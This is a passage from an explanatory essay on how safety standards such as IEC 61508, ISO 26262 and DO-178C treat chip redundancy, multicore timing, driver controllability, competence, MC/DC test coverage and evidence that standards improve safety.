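Redundancy is also difficult to achieve on a single chip. A designer can put two processors on one piece of silicon and have them compare results, but the two share a power supply and heat up together, and one crack can damage both. If each processor fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands and one failure in 20 affects both, they will fail together about once in 20,000 demands. That is 50 times as often as independent processors with the same failure rate, which would fail together about once in a million demands.

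In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, Annex E of Part 2 sets conditions for redundancy on one chip, and Annex F lists ways to avoid design mistakes in custom circuits. The consultancy exida counts about 27 pages on semiconductors in that edition, mostly in Parts 2 and 7.

The third edition moves this material, including two annexes of Part 7, into a new normative part, IEC 61508-2-1, which runs to more than 100 pages. The new part divides chips into classes 0, 1 and 2 and clarifies the restrictions on using standard (class 0) chips in a safety system. It also extends the detailed design measures to analogue circuits, which most sensors need, and changes how engineers analyse redundancy on a chip.

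ISO addressed chips earlier, in Part 11 of ISO 26262 (2018), which covers digital and analogue chips, programmable logic, sensors and multi-core processors. But Part 11 is only informative, whereas the IEC's new part will contain requirements. Chip makers that sell to both car and machinery manufacturers will have to work with both documents.

### Several cores sharing one memory

A processor core runs one program at a time, or a few in turn. For decades, chip makers made single cores faster, but since the mid-2000s they have mostly put several cores on each chip. Running two aircraft functions on two cores of one chip saves weight and power, but the cores usually share memory and the connection to it.

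This breaks a calculation that aviation engineers had relied on. Flight software has to finish its work on time, so DO-178 has developers determine its worst-case execution time, the longest it could take. Suppose a program must finish within 10 milliseconds. Running alone, it needs at most 6, with 4 for calculation and 2 for memory access. If three other cores use the memory constantly and the hardware serves all four in turn, each access may take four times as long. The unchanged program then needs 4 + 8 = 12 milliseconds and misses its deadline.

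The slowdown depends on what the other programs are doing, so testing each program alone does not reveal it. A fault in an unimportant program can also delay a critical one by sending too many requests to memory. Chip makers often keep the details of the shared connection secret, which makes it hard for an avionics firm to calculate the worst case.

DO-178C has no guidance specific to this problem. An international group of certification authorities published a position paper in 2014 and an expanded version, CAST-32A, in 2016. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) turned the approach into formal guidance in 2022, and the FAA followed in January 2024. Developers must find the channels through which programs can interfere with one another, and either prevent the interference or show that its effects stay within limits. They must then verify timing with all the programs running together,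 unless they have shown that the platform separates the programs well enough to test them separately.

Multicore processors had been common in office computers for more than fifteen years when the FAA's guidance appeared. Part of this delay was deliberate, since avionics firms could keep buying single-core processors and did not need the guidance until those became scarce or too slow.

### Lists of techniques or objectives with supplements

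The IEC and RTCA deal with new methods differently. Part 3 of IEC 61508 has tables that rate techniques for each SIL as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or give no recommendation. In the 2010 edition, the IEC highly recommends formal methods for specifying software only at SIL 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique must justify the decision and agree it with the assessor. DO-178 sets objectives and leaves the method mostly to developers, with supplements for methods that the objectives do not fit.

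A small company without specialists can choose techniques from a list, and an assessor can quickly see what the company did. A firm whose method is missing from the list or rated too low has a harder time, because it must persuade its assessor with little support from the standard.

Lists also age quickly. In 2010 the IEC still highly recommended structured programming at every SIL, and it rated the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. A rating reflects what the committee knew when it voted, and it stays in force until the next edition, which took twelve years the first time and will have taken more than sixteen the second. The IEC now uses something like supplements too, and has partly avoided the wait by publishing separate technical specifications between editions. One from 2016 sets requirements for software proven in use, and Genorma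 reports that the third edition refers to another, from 2024, on formal methods.

Objectives last longer than lists of approved methods. DO-178B had 66 objectives for level A software and DO-178C has 71, even though programming changed a great deal in the nineteen years between them. The objective on worst-case execution time is still right for multicore processors, though it is harder to meet because the method developers used no longer works. A list of approved timing methods would have become misleading.

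Objectives leave users uncertain about how to apply them. Between 1992 and 2011, every firm that wanted to use object-oriented code had to work out what the objectives meant for that code and negotiate with a regulator, without knowing whether the next project would get the same answer. Supplements remove much of that uncertainty, but they are slow to produce, and the object-oriented one came eleven years after work on the handbook had begun. Users must also buy each supplement. EUROCAE charges non-members 215 euros for its edition of DO-332, *Object-oriented technology supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012), which is little compared with the cost of the verification work.

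Supplements can also go out of date. Elliott writes that the object-oriented group wanted to keep DO-332 independent of particular languages but concentrated on Ada, Java and C++. He thought the group had allowed for functional languages, which work quite differently, and said this would become clear in ten years. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* still refers to the original versions of all three supplements.

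DO-178's objectives also depend more on particular technologies than RTCA intended. Elliott points out that some name a specific technique. At level A, for example, tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This measure suits code with explicit decisions but gives little information about a program whose choices are in tables.

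Some engineers wanted the committee to go much further. In 2005, Holloway told it that DO-178B was mostly prescriptive and that standards should instead require a cogent argument for safety. Martyn Thomas, of the British software company Praxis, wrote that the relationship between process and product was "simply too weak to justify any confidence" in a system's safety. The committee considered removing the prescriptive content but decided against it. According to Brosgol and Comar, it reasoned that DO-178B worked, since no one had died in commercial aviation because of software approved at level A, and that experience with goal-based standards was mixed. The safety record is a reasonable argument for keeping the existing requirements, but it comes from the kind of software DO-178B was written for and provides little evidence about newer kinds.

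NASA has since published a more abstract alternative, the Overarching Properties. A developer would have to show that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the product behaves as specified, and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. These properties apply equally to a hand-written program, a table of settings and a chip, so new technology is unlikely to make them obsolete. But they come with no guidance on how to demonstrate them, so developers and regulators would have to agree, for each project, on what counts as enough evidence.

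## Assumptions about drivers, engineers and assessors

People have to apply a standard whether it lists techniques or sets objectives, and other people often have to react when the product fails. The early editions took much of this for granted. ISO 26262 lets engineers count on drivers to prevent many of the accidents that a fault could cause. In 1998, the IEC put its advice on engineers' competence in a non-mandatory annex.

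### How the driver lowers a rating

Engineers rate a hazard by assigning it a class for each of three factors. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may be fatal). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 (highly probable situations). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). ISO defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", who may be the driver, passengers or people near the car.

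*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, reproduces ISO's table for combining the classes. If no class is 0, the rating depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A hazard with a lower total needs only ordinary quality management.

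Suppose a fault could kill someone (S3) in a situation that drivers meet all the time (E4). If few drivers could control the car, the hazard is C3, the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and the rating is D. If most could, it is C2, the total is 9, and the rating is C. If nearly all could, it is C1, the total is 8, and the rating is B. Assuming that nearly all drivers could control the car, rather than few, therefore lowers the rating by two levels, as much as if the situation were two exposure classes rarer.

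Taking the driver's ability to control a fault into account is a sensible way to direct engineering effort. Brewer and colleagues gave ASIL D to electric power steering that turns the car by itself, but only ASIL B to a sudden loss of power assistance, after which the driver can still steer by hand. If engineers did not count on the driver, they would have to guard against both faults equally.

The classes still depend on judgement, so two manufacturers may classify the same fault differently. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a common method and example ratings for systems that control a car's motion.

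### When nobody is watching the road

Driver assistance weakens the case for this credit. Many cars combine lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, with automatic speed control. The industry calls this combination Level 2 automation, and the driver must supervise it constantly and be ready to take over at once. From Level 3 upwards, the driver does not have to watch the road while the system is driving. Brewer and colleagues rated the same faults for each level, and rated Level 2 twice, once with a driver who is watching and once with a driver who is not.

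| Fault in lane centring | Level 1, or Level 2 with driver watching | Level 2, driver not watching | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers too little, so the car leaves its lane | B | D | D |
| Switches off without warning | B | D | D |
| Steers too much, so the car leaves its lane | D | D | D |

In the first two rows, the rating rises from B to D only because the driver is not ready to react. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 gave no clear guidance on controllability for Levels 4 and 5, where a car may have no steering wheel or pedals. Brewer and colleagues used C3 for those levels.

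A higher rating can require different hardware. If a driver is watching, a faulty steering system can switch itself off and sound a warning. Two controllers are enough for this, because the system can shut down whenever they disagree. If nobody is ready to steer, the system has to keep working after its first fault, which may take three controllers that vote or a second system that steers the car by braking the wheels on one side. Power steering that is safe in an ordinary car may therefore be unsafe in an automated one.

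Research on supervision suggests that inattentive drivers are not rare. Brewer and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which people who had spent less than an hour in an automated car braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later than when they drove themselves. At 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), the car travels another 24 to 45 metres in that time. Inattentive drivers needed about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a lane-departure warning, but other studies found that they took around 10 seconds, or 300 metres at that speed, to refocus on the road. Delays in real traffic may differ, because drivers in a simulator face no risk of injury.

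A driver who reacts quickly may still do the wrong thing. After several minutes of automated driving, drivers may not know that the tyres have lost grip or that a nearby car is behaving erratically, because the system has been compensating. They also have to work out which functions are still on, partly by noticing which icons have gone out.

A small share of inattentive drivers can account for most crashes. Suppose lane centring fails once in 100,000 hours, and drivers who are watching recover 99 times out of 100. If every driver is watching, there will be one crash in 10 million hours. Now suppose one driver in five is not watching, and half of those crash when the system fails. The chance of a crash after a failure rises from 1% to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%, so crashes become almost eleven times as frequent. These figures are invented, but they show how a judgement based on the typical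 driver can badly underestimate the risk.

Controllability also depends on the product engineers are rating. Psychologists have held since 1908 that people perform a task best at a moderate level of arousal, and a system that hardly ever fails gives its supervisor little to do. Making lane centring more reliable may therefore make its remaining failures harder to control. Uber relied on its test operator, and Boeing on pilots, much as ISO 26262 relies on drivers.

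The legal position has not changed much. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) explains that a driver using assistance features generally has similar responsibilities to the driver of a car without them. The driver is therefore responsible for watching the road, but that is poor evidence that drivers do so. Brewer and colleagues treated an unengaged driver as foreseeable misuse, which is a better basis for a rating because it starts from how drivers behave.

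### Competence from 1998 to the third edition

An installer at Brazendale's chemicals plant left out a ground connection, causing a fault that lasted six years. The first edition of IEC 61508 covered the competence of people in an informative annex, Annex B. *Training*, a page in a Schneider Electric product manual, summarises the annex as a call for suitable training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications, which companies should assess for each application.

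In *A fresh approach to functional safety*, Curtis (2011), who worked at Siemens, explains that competence had been a normative requirement only for people who carried out functional safety assessments. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 extended the requirement to everyone with a defined task in the system's life, and companies had to identify these people. The change partly brought the standard into line with IEC 61511, the process industry's version, which had contained much of it since 2003. The second edition of IEC 61511, in 2016, raised the requirements again and, according to Primatech, applied them to process safety specialists who support functional safety work.

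Competence here means being able to do a particular job. For example, the 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* note that someone who installs a pressure transmitter does not need to be a functional safety expert. An expert in one part of the work may also know little about another. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, recalls a senior safety engineer at a very large company telling colleagues that nobody could do anything effective about Triton, the malware that attacked a refinery's safety controllers, a claim Ladkin thought plainly wrong.

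Companies found the new duty hard to carry out. HSE published guidance with the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) and the British Computer Society. The IET added a detailed code of practice in 2015, which many users found daunting, and published a simpler framework in 2022.

The IEC lists more detailed competence requirements among the main changes in the third edition. The list in the February 2025 draft does not mention competence, so the committee probably expanded these requirements after national committees had commented on the draft.

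### Safety management and quality management

Competent people also need an organisation that gives them the right work. The 61508 Association's *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world* (2024), a slide presentation reviewing the 25 years since the first edition, reports that many companies assumed their quality management system was enough. Quality management checks that a company follows its procedures and delivers what it specified, so somebody has to check separately whether the specification will protect people.

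Companies also left the studies that set SILs to their control and instrument engineers, and process, mechanical and safety engineers took several years to become involved. The pressure vessel needs a SIL 2 shutdown to keep bursts to one in 5,000 years, because its pressure climbs too high about once in ten years. A control engineer who believes this happens only once in 100 years will accept a shutdown that fails one time in 50, which is SIL 1. The process engineer is most likely to know how often the pressure climbs too high.

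Safety functions can be specified too strictly as well as too loosely. Curtis cites an oil and gas company that reviewed one project and found 65% of its safety functions over-engineered, 25% correct and 10% under-engineered. The 61508 Association points out that it is hard to persuade regulators that weakening a protection is an improvement, so a company that has specified too much may be unable to undo it. One project is not enough to estimate how common these errors are, and Curtis does not report who did the original studies.

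The presentation also links several accidents to poor functional safety management, including Buncefield and the Texas City refinery explosion, both in 2005. It lists them on one slide without identifying the management failure in each case. The list is the Association's opinion and cannot replace an accident investigation. A switch like the one at Buncefield may fail because of bad maintenance, poor design or wear, and only the first two would support the Association's point.

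ISO 26262 went further than IEC 61508 in describing how an organisation should behave. Its 2011 edition already had a clause on safety culture, meaning the habits and incentives that decide whether people raise safety problems and whether managers act on them. The 2018 edition added a clause on managing safety anomalies and listed it among the main changes. An anomaly might be a test driver's report of an unexplained warning light. Without a set procedure, the report may stay with the engineer who received it, and if the car passes its next test, nobody has an obvious reason to look at it again. The annex with more detail on safety culture is informative, meaning it is not binding, probably because an auditor can check much more easily whether a procedure exists than whether staff feel able to use it.

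### Independent assessors

An engineer who has misunderstood a hazard will probably misunderstand it again when checking the work. IEC 61508 has therefore always required some independence, which can mean a different person, department or organisation. The two tables on independence in the 1998 edition covered only functional safety assessment, which judges whether a system has achieved the safety it needs. According to Intertek (2026), a certification company, the required independence increases with the risk and the SIL.

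Intertek adds that companies often mistake the assessment for a final audit. The standard calls for several assessments as the design develops. If an assessor sees the pressure vessel's specification before anyone writes code, correcting the limit means changing one line of text. Once the plant is ready to start, the same correction requires new software, new tests and a delay that managers will want to avoid.

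In the third edition, independence applies to more of the work. The 2025 draft has separate tables for three kinds of activity:

- verification, which checks each stage of development against the one before;
- validation, which checks the finished system against its safety requirements;
- audit and assessment, which examine whether people followed the procedures and whether the result is safe.

It also has a new clause on audits, and exida lists audits and independence among the changes to Part 1. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 similarly gave confirmation reviews, in which independent people check important documents, their own clause.

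Independence does not help much if the assessor works from the same mistaken document. An outside organisation may also know less about the plant, and the company that wants its approval usually pays its fee. Assessors therefore need both independence and competence, and a rule that strengthens only one can make the other harder to achieve.

### Operators and other people in the system

The IEC now asks more of engineers and assessors, but its requirements about the people who operate safety systems have hardly changed. According to a note in the 1998 scope of IEC 61508, a person can form part of a safety-related system, but human factors in its design are "not considered in detail". The committee did not change this note in 2010, as the IEC redline shows, and the 2025 draft has almost the same words.

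The gap can affect the calculated risk. Suppose an alarm gives an operator time to stop the feed before the pressure reaches the shutdown limit. With the shutdown alone, the vessel bursts about once in 5,000 years. If the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the operator and the shutdown fail independently, it bursts about once in 50,000 years. If the operator has heard too many false alarms and misses half of the real ones, it bursts about once in 10,000 years. Whether an operator responds depends on how many alarms sound, how clear they are and how much time remains, all of which are design decisions.

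A new sentence in the introduction to the 2025 draft states that a safety strategy "shall" consider the influence of humans. But a company shows conformity by meeting the numbered clauses, not the introduction. In the final text, the IEC limits its requirements on human factors to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers to outside guidance.

Ladkin, who helped to write the new wording, said in 2022 that it consisted largely of references to the substantial existing literature. The IEC had planned a separate standard on human factors in functional safety, but the plan "fell through". Ladkin thought the German committee might revive it when key people had more time. As with nominal performance in ISO 26262, the committee knew about the subject and left it out, expecting another document to cover it, but this time nobody has written that document.

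### Whether rules on competence change outcomes

The evidence that competence requirements prevent accidents is weak. The 61508 Association credits better-trained teams with improving the studies that set SILs, and reports that the number of competent engineers has grown. But it also credits software tools and formal oversight, which spread in the same years, and gives no figures to separate the effects of training, tools and oversight.

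The number of qualified engineers also does not show how many are competent. Generowicz (2013), in *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety*, notes that the number of people with the main functional safety certificates had increased rapidly, but calls these certificates "an indication only of training and knowledge". HSE's inspectors had found that many companies at hazardous sites had tables of the competence each job required, but few had a way to assess it. The companies commonly assumed that courses, qualifications and years of experience were enough.

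There are still good reasons for the rules. Human error was behind most of the incidents that HSE analysed, and a duty to name everyone responsible for a task makes it easier to find out what went wrong. These are arguments that competence matters, but a rule may produce certificates and paperwork without producing much competence.

The dates of the two IEC standards offer one way to test whether competence rules work. Process companies that followed IEC 61511 had binding rules on competence from 2003, while companies that used only IEC 61508 had them from 2010. If the rules work, errors in specifications and SIL studies should have fallen earlier in the process industry. The industries differ in many other ways, so even a clear difference would not prove that the rules caused it.

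## Requirements without recorded reasons

Engineers and regulators need competence partly because standards leave so much to their judgement. DO-178B listed what developers had to show at each software level but rarely explained how an objective contributed to safety. Engineers who do not know the reason for a rule cannot work out what it means for an unusual product, so they have to copy the last project or ask a regulator, and the next regulator may disagree.

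### What the industry told the FAA

In the 1990s, aircraft and equipment makers complained to the FAA that software approval cost too much and that some of the required work had little value. The FAA commissioned a team of independent specialists, including Kelly Hayhurst of NASA, to find out whether costs could be cut without reducing safety. More than 120 people attended the team's first workshop and raised more than 200 issues, which the team condensed into 14, as Hayhurst, Holloway and colleagues (1998) report in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*. At a second workshop, participants ranked inconsistent interpretation of policy by the FAA's certification offices first among their complaints.

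The team then surveyed the industry, because people who attend a workshop about a problem are likely to have that problem. Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999) published the results in a second report with the same main title. Of the 416 people who registered, from more than 70 companies, 300 replied and 292 gave usable answers. The sample was not random, because nobody had a list of everyone who worked on such software and the companies decided who took part.

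About 70% of respondents were satisfied with the approval process or neutral about it. But 52% disagreed that they had enough information to interpret DO-178B. This was the only one of eight topics on which most answers were negative. Hayhurst and colleagues gave three reasons why the standard needed so much interpretation. It stated what was required but not how to develop software, some of its terms were ambiguous, and it required unusual practices without explaining enough of the background.

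Only 77 respondents knew their main FAA office well enough to rate it. Of these, 52 had worked with more than one office, and 39 of the 52 had received inconsistent guidance or interpretations from different offices in the previous three years. Most of the 39 said this had caused major extra costs. Half of the 77 said an office had gone back on a verbal agreement, and they most often attributed this to changes in FAA staff.

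The numbers are small, and the team did not ask the regulators, who might have said that the firms presented different evidence. Still, if a change of staff can reverse a decision about the same project, the decision depended heavily on who read the standard.

The answers on derived requirements show how a rule can lose its purpose. Derived requirements are those that developers add themselves and have to report for safety assessment. For example, the programmers of the pressure controller might decide that it should ignore any reading more than 5 bar above the previous one, because electrical noise causes such jumps. Nobody asked for this requirement, and it could hide a real surge.

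Only 9% of respondents reported derived requirements as DO-178B prescribed. About 40% linked the new requirement to a somewhat related existing one, and another 21% wrote a placeholder for it to link to. Either practice makes the records look complete and can leave the safety assessors uninformed. Yet both are reasonable if the rule exists to keep records tidy, and DO-178B did little to rule out that reading. The safety assessment was worth doing, because 23% of all respondents said that a derived requirement had led to a safety-related design change.

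DO-178C changed the definition of a derived requirement. According to Pothon, a requirement now counts as derived if it specifies behaviour beyond the higher-level requirements, even if developers can trace it to one of them. Developers must also record why each derived requirement exists.

### Hidden objectives

DO-178B has an annex of tables that list the objectives for each software level, and many developers treated those tables as the whole standard. Some duties, which Pothon calls hidden objectives, appeared only in the body of the text or were implied by the tables without being listed.

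DO-178C has five more objectives for level A than DO-178B. Two of them cover parameter data files. The other three spell out or split duties that were already in DO-178B.

One of the three is about code that the compiler adds. Suppose the pressure controller keeps its last 60 readings in a list. Before each access, some compilers add a check that the position is within the list and a branch that stops the program if it isn't. The source code has no such branch, so tests that run every line of source can leave it untested. At level A, developers must find and verify any instructions that they cannot trace directly to the source code. DO-178B stated this requirement in a passage on test coverage, but not in its tables.

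The survey suggests that many developers missed the requirement or did not think it applied. Of the respondents with level A experience, 57% had traced source code to compiled code. Of those who had traced it, three-quarters said the tracing had led to additional verification. In that group, 41% found further errors, and half of those who found errors said they were safety-related. Together, these shares imply that about 15% of the respondents who did the tracing found a safety-related error as a result.

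DO-178C put the duty in the tables and extended it from compilers to the other tools that produce the final program. Pothon points out that the standard still does not specify what the additional verification should consist of. Developers can no longer overlook the objective, but they still have to agree with a regulator on how to meet it.

The two remaining additions concern quality assurance. Quality assurance staff must now obtain assurance that the project's plans and standards comply with DO-178C and agree with one another. DO-178B had implied this by listing quality assurance records among the outputs of planning. RTCA also split an objective on following plans and standards into two, so that level D developers have to follow their plans but not their development standards.

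The FAA's guide for its own engineers lists different items as "hidden objectives". They include tracing requirements in both directions, which the guide describes as part of DO-178B but "obscured", and software that airlines may modify themselves. Even specialists explaining the new edition thus disagreed about what had been hidden in the old one.

### Objectives and activities

DO-178B also described activities, the usual ways of meeting its objectives, but its tables did not refer to them, and some objectives had no matching activity. For example, the standard treated the flow of data through a program as part of the software's architecture but listed no activity for designing it. DO-178C adds the missing activities, and its tables cite the relevant activities beside each objective.

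Developers can still choose other activities, but the new tables may narrow that freedom in practice. The FAA tells its engineers to check for evidence of all the listed activities and to expect a documented request for approval of any alternative. The developer must then argue that the alternative serves the objective equally well, which is difficult without knowing what the objective is for.

### A coverage rule worked through

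Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) was the rule that provoked the most argument of this kind. It is the level A measure that requires tests to show each condition in a decision changing the outcome by itself.

Suppose the shutdown valve must close when the pressure is high and the maintenance override is off, or when an operator presses the stop button. The decision has three true-or-false conditions, so there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

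| Test | Pressure high | Override off | Button pressed | Valve closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pressure but have different outcomes, so the pressure alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the override, and tests 3 and 4 for the button. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, compared with 2ⁿ to cover every combination. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

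At level B, the tests only have to produce both outcomes of the decision, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough. A program that checked only the pressure would pass both but fail test 3, and a program that ignored the button would fail test 4.

MC/DC can still miss a serious mistake. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets, so that the valve closes only when the pressure is high and either the override is off or someone presses the button. This program gives the right answer in all four tests, which achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But if an operator sees a leak at normal pressure and presses the button, the valve stays open. A tester who started from the requirement that the button always closes the valve would probably have tried it at normal pressure.

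Four tests chosen from the code are enough if the purpose of MC/DC is to provide a method for writing tests. If its purpose is to check how thoroughly requirements-based tests have exercised the code, the tests must come from the requirements first, and any gap in coverage is a reason to look for a missing test, a missing requirement or unnecessary code.

In the late 1990s, 59% of level A respondents tested against requirements first and used the results to decide whether they needed more tests, while about a third measured coverage independently of those tests. Thirteen said they did not perform MC/DC on either the source code or the compiled code, although level A required it. DO-178C now makes clear that only tests based on requirements count towards coverage, and RTCA removed a note that had encouraged readers to think otherwise.

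Three-quarters of the level A respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive, and 71% said it rarely or never found errors. But 21 people said they had found safety-critical errors with it, contrary to a common belief in the industry. Respondents split almost evenly on its value. Hayhurst and colleagues recommended that the FAA, the industry and RTCA document the intent of the MC/DC objective.

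The definition caused a separate dispute. Under DO-178B, a tester had to vary one condition while holding all the others fixed. DO-178C also accepts tests in which other conditions change, as long as those changes cannot affect the outcome. In the table, tests 2 and 4 differ in all three conditions, but the combination of high pressure and override off is false in both, so only the button can explain why the outcome changed. Engineers call this masking, because the state of some conditions hides the effect of others. Tests 2 and 4 demonstrate the effect of the button under the new definition but not under a literal reading of the old one.

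For some decisions, the old wording was impossible to satisfy. Suppose the valve must close if the plant is running and the pressure is high, or if the plant is not running and the temperature is high. "Running" and "not running" depend on the same variable, so a tester cannot change one while holding the other fixed. With masking, the tester can keep the pressure high and the temperature normal and switch the plant from running to not running. The valve closes when the plant is running and stays open when it is not. The second half of the decision is false both times because the temperature is normal, so the change must have come from the "running" condition in the first half.

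Developers needed to know whether tests that relied on masking satisfied DO-178B. According to Pothon, regulators already accepted them in practice, so DO-178C made official what many projects were doing. The new definition was still hard to follow, so the committee had to explain it in DO-248C, the companion document to DO-178C, with examples and separate names for the variants.

### A rationale that came too late

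RTCA and EUROCAE had recognised the missing reasons as a problem. When they set up the joint committee in December 2004 to revise DO-178B, they told it to document the rationale for each objective. The committee planned to do this early, which would have helped members resolve arguments about the text, but Pothon reports that it did not finish in time. The rationale appeared in DO-248C, which offers supporting information but no guidance.

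The delay removed much of the benefit for the revision. If members try to write down the reason for an objective and cannot agree on one, they learn that the objective needs work, but they can change it only before the text is final. The committee had instructions to keep the basic principles and avoid making compliance harder, so it might not have changed much anyway.

There is also a case for leaving reasons out. Committee members often find it easier to agree on a rule than on why they want it. One may support MC/DC because it finds errors and another because it shows whether the tests are thorough, and both can vote for the same rule. A committee that insisted on a single reason might have taken longer than seven years. Reasons written down more than a decade after the original decisions also may not be the ones that persuaded the original authors.

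Even with a rationale for individual objectives, DO-178C has no overall argument that meeting all of them makes the software fit to fly. In 2012 the FAA and NASA began sponsoring an attempt to reconstruct one. Holloway (2015) presented it in *Explicate '78* as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. Holloway and Graydon (2018) published a fuller version in an FAA report with the same main title. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case, and AI developers have begun to use safety cases too.

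The claim behind DO-178C is that software "performs its intended function with a level of confidence in safety" that meets the regulations. In outline, an argument for it has to go through these steps:

- the system requirements given to the software developers are right;
- the software requirements, design, code and compiled program each agree with the step before;
- the program does nothing harmful beyond what its requirements specify;
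- the evidence for all this is trustworthy, because the developers tested the same version that they delivered and followed their plans.

DO-178C's objectives support the last three steps and assume the first, which is the one that failed in the 737 MAX. Laying out the steps also clarifies the purpose of individual rules. MC/DC, for instance, supports the claim that testing was thorough, so an engineer who proposes another method knows what it has to match. But a reconstruction can only show an argument that would justify the objectives, not what the 1992 committee had in mind or whether each step holds for real software.

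### Whether following a standard makes systems safer

Only the record of systems that engineers have built could provide evidence that the argument holds. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concluded that nobody had established a universal correlation between process and dependability, and recommended that developers make an explicit case that each system is dependable. The council still considered a rigorous process essential. If a company cannot show that the program it tested is the one it installed, its test results are worthless, but showing this does not make the program correct. The council also described the record of software certification schemes in general as mixed, with some largely ineffective and others counterproductive.

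Graydon and Holloway (2015), in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, reported on a May 2014 workshop to work out how researchers could test software safety standards. They argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and that the experiment is unplanned if nobody collects the right data.

A first difficulty is deciding what "works" means. A standard might limit the uncertainty about whether a system is safe, prevent particular mistakes, teach developers good practice, keep incompetent firms out, or give regulators a reason to demand changes. Showing each of these effects takes different evidence. A vague standard could fail to guide developers and still help a skilled regulator block an unsafe product.

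The main evidence in favour is the clean accident record that Daniels and Tudor found for aircraft software developed under DO-178B. As Littlewood and Strigini objected, the record alone does not show that the standard caused it.

Accidents are so rare that a clean record is only weak evidence that a standard works. Suppose software faults caused an average of one fatal accident per 500 million flight hours under the standard and two without it, and airlines flew 50 million hours a year. The chance of a decade without such an accident would be e⁻¹, or 37%, with the standard and e⁻², or 14%, without it. Someone who initially thought the standard was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should be only about 73% confident that it halves the risk after a clean decade. These figures are invented, and the real comparison is harder because no similar fleet flies without the standard.

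Graydon and Holloway suggest that careful developers may both comply with standards and build safe systems, which would also explain the record. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

The 1999 survey gives some idea of where DO-178B changes what companies do. Of the respondents, 73% said their companies would do as much or almost as much quality assurance if the standard did not require it, but only 24% said this of MC/DC. Among those with experience of tool qualification, more than 63% said their companies would do substantially less of it or none. Yet 57% of that group had found errors in a verification tool while qualifying it, and 44% had found errors in a development tool. The standard may therefore make the most difference through the activities that companies like least, although respondents' predictions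 about their employers are uncertain.

An accident count also misses faults that did not kill anyone. In February 2005, a fuel-management computer developed a fault on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Faulty software logic kept the failing computer in control even though a working backup was available. One engine lost power and a second began to fluctuate before the pilot landed safely in Amsterdam, according to the National Research Council.

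Such faults are not very rare. In the 1999 survey, 28% of respondents had worked on a system with DO-178B software in which a software-related error led to a service bulletin or an airworthiness directive, the notices that tell operators how to correct a problem. They attributed 69 errors to requirements, 32 to design and 35 to coding. Only 37% of the respondents who had seen no such errors thought DO-178B had made a major contribution to their absence. These answers are opinions, and some of these respondents may have meant that software errors seldom mattered in their systems.

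Researchers could learn more by testing conditions that a standard must meet to work. One is that different assessors reach the same conclusion from the same text. DO-178B did badly on this in the survey, though the evidence came from the firms rather than the assessors. Passing such a test would not prove that a standard makes systems safer, since the standard might not meet some other condition, but failing it would give a committee something specific to repair.

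Another approach is to compare the dangerous faults that remain in software developed to different levels. If level A software has at least as many as level C software of similar size and difficulty, the extra objectives for level A probably have little effect. The comparison needs defect records from many companies, collected in the same way. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could make the records anonymous, because companies fear that releasing them would help competitors or people suing them.

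## What starts a revision and what limits it

Companies rarely release the defect records that would show whether a standard works, so committees have revised standards for other reasons. The gaps between editions vary widely. RTCA replaced DO-178 after three years, DO-178A after seven and DO-178B after nineteen. The second edition of IEC 61508 came twelve years after the first, and the third will come more than sixteen years after the second. ISO replaced the first edition of ISO 26262 after seven years.

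Each gap includes a wait before anyone reopened the text, then a period of drafting. The table uses Elliott's dates for the DO-178 committees. For IEC 61508, it covers the time from the IEC's request for feedback in 2017 to the close of the final vote in 2026.

| New edition | Years since previous edition | Years before work began | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| DO-178B | 7 | 4 | 3 |
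| DO-178C | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| IEC 61508, third edition | 16 | 7 | 9 |

Both periods grew with each edition of DO-178. More companies relied on the text each time, so a change probably affected more of them, and more people wanted a say in it.

### Drafts and votes

The IEC and ISO work through national standards bodies, which send experts to the working groups and cast one vote per country. ISO asks these bodies at least every five years whether to keep, revise or withdraw each standard, so a review does not always lead to a revision.

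If the decision is to revise, the experts write a committee draft and the countries comment on it. According to Ladkin, the IEC released this draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 around the start of October 2022 and took comments into January 2023. After dealing with the comments, the experts write a draft for voting. Countries have twelve weeks to vote and can still ask for technical changes. In the final vote, which closed in November 2026 for this edition, they can only accept or reject the text.

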